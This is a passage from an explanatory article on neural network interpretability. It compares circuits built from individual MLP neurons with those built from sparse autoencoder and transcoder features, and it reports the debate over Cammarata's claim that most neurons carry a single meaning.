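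In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for a near-perfect result on both measures. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. Earlier studies had found that neurons performed far worse, which Arora's team attributes to those studies using the MLP's output coordinates and a noisy method for ranking units.

That method, Integrated Gradients, changes a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another (for example, with "athletes" instead of "athlete") and averages the gradients along the way. Arora's team replaced it with RelP, which treats every nonlinear function as a fixed multiplication for a given sentence, so a unit's importance is the change in its activation times a single gradient. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits with Integrated Gradients, but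 the difference disappeared with RelP.

The result also held in two Gemma models, and when the search used only the original sentences, without the contrasting versions. The second finding matters because ordinary text doesn't come with contrasting pairs.

MLP activations and outputs differ by more than a rotation. In this model, the activation vector has 14,336 coordinates and the output vector has 4,096, so a rotated copy of the activations would be a closer control. But a roughly hundredfold difference in circuit size is hard to attribute to the number of coordinates, especially since the activations gave the smaller circuits despite having more coordinates.

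In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use a test that doesn't require choosing a behaviour. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate a whole MLP block. It learns its own input and output directions, so its design doesn't favour copying individual neurons. After restricting the original MLP to a sparse set of active neurons, the study counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if both its directions had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

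Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers, sometimes more than half. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are extremely unlikely to have a cosine of 0.7. The neuron features also reappeared in different training runs, unlike many features of sparse autoencoders, and they accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model.

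Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output better than neurons did and were better at recovering fine-grained concepts. But a version of the model that kept only its most important neurons was a more faithful replacement. So the better choice depends on whether the goal is to imitate the model's behaviour or to find a specific concept in it.

### Neurons or directions

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers should study neurons directly because most of them have one main meaning. Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. In a well-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

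Cammarata now describes the neuron as a detector of V-shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to dobermann faces or snail shells. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that, according to a later revision of the essay, the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V-shape as their common feature.

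The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes the example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated.

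The essay also includes two audits. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, tools that Cammarata had worked on at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range.)

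Mowshowitz objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the models, methods and standards for success differ. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

The disagreement about definitions is hard to settle by looking at neurons alone, because a person or an AI tool looking for a common theme can usually find one. With enough steps, for example, one can connect "iy" to "do it yourself". Comparing the neurons with random directions from a rotated copy would help because it applies the same standard to both. If the same tools also found one main meaning in 90% of random directions, the audit would show little about neurons, but if they found one in 20%,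 the neurons would clearly be special, whatever definition one prefers. The BERT result is a reason to run this control, though it did not concern MLP neurons.

Studying neurons also has practical advantages. The model computes with its neurons, so describing it in terms of them introduces no reconstruction error. Arora's team adds that the features an autoencoder learns can split one concept into several or absorb parts of others. Each version of a model also needs its own trained autoencoder, so following a model through training takes a lot of compute.

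The first argument for studying directions is that single neurons don't isolate some concepts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the network Cammarata re-examined, and decomposed some polysemantic neurons into features with more specific meanings. In the residual stream, de Varda found a large gap between the original axes and the best rotation, so most of the information about the tested properties does not lie on single coordinates. Circles and other curved arrangements need at least two directions, and a method based on distances finds them however the axes are rotated.

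Nanda also notes that a model may use neurons in combination, so that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks together represent something that neither represents alone. We could then describe each neuron correctly and still miss what the model is doing. Arora's team reports a milder version of this problem, that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and wants better ways of grouping them.

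The choice of method may therefore depend on the part of the network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. Balsam considers MLP blocks already fairly sparse and tractable. For the residual stream, Balsam favours methods that look for small subspaces, in which a concept such as "rabbit" occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, and for attention, expects researchers to decompose the weights themselves.
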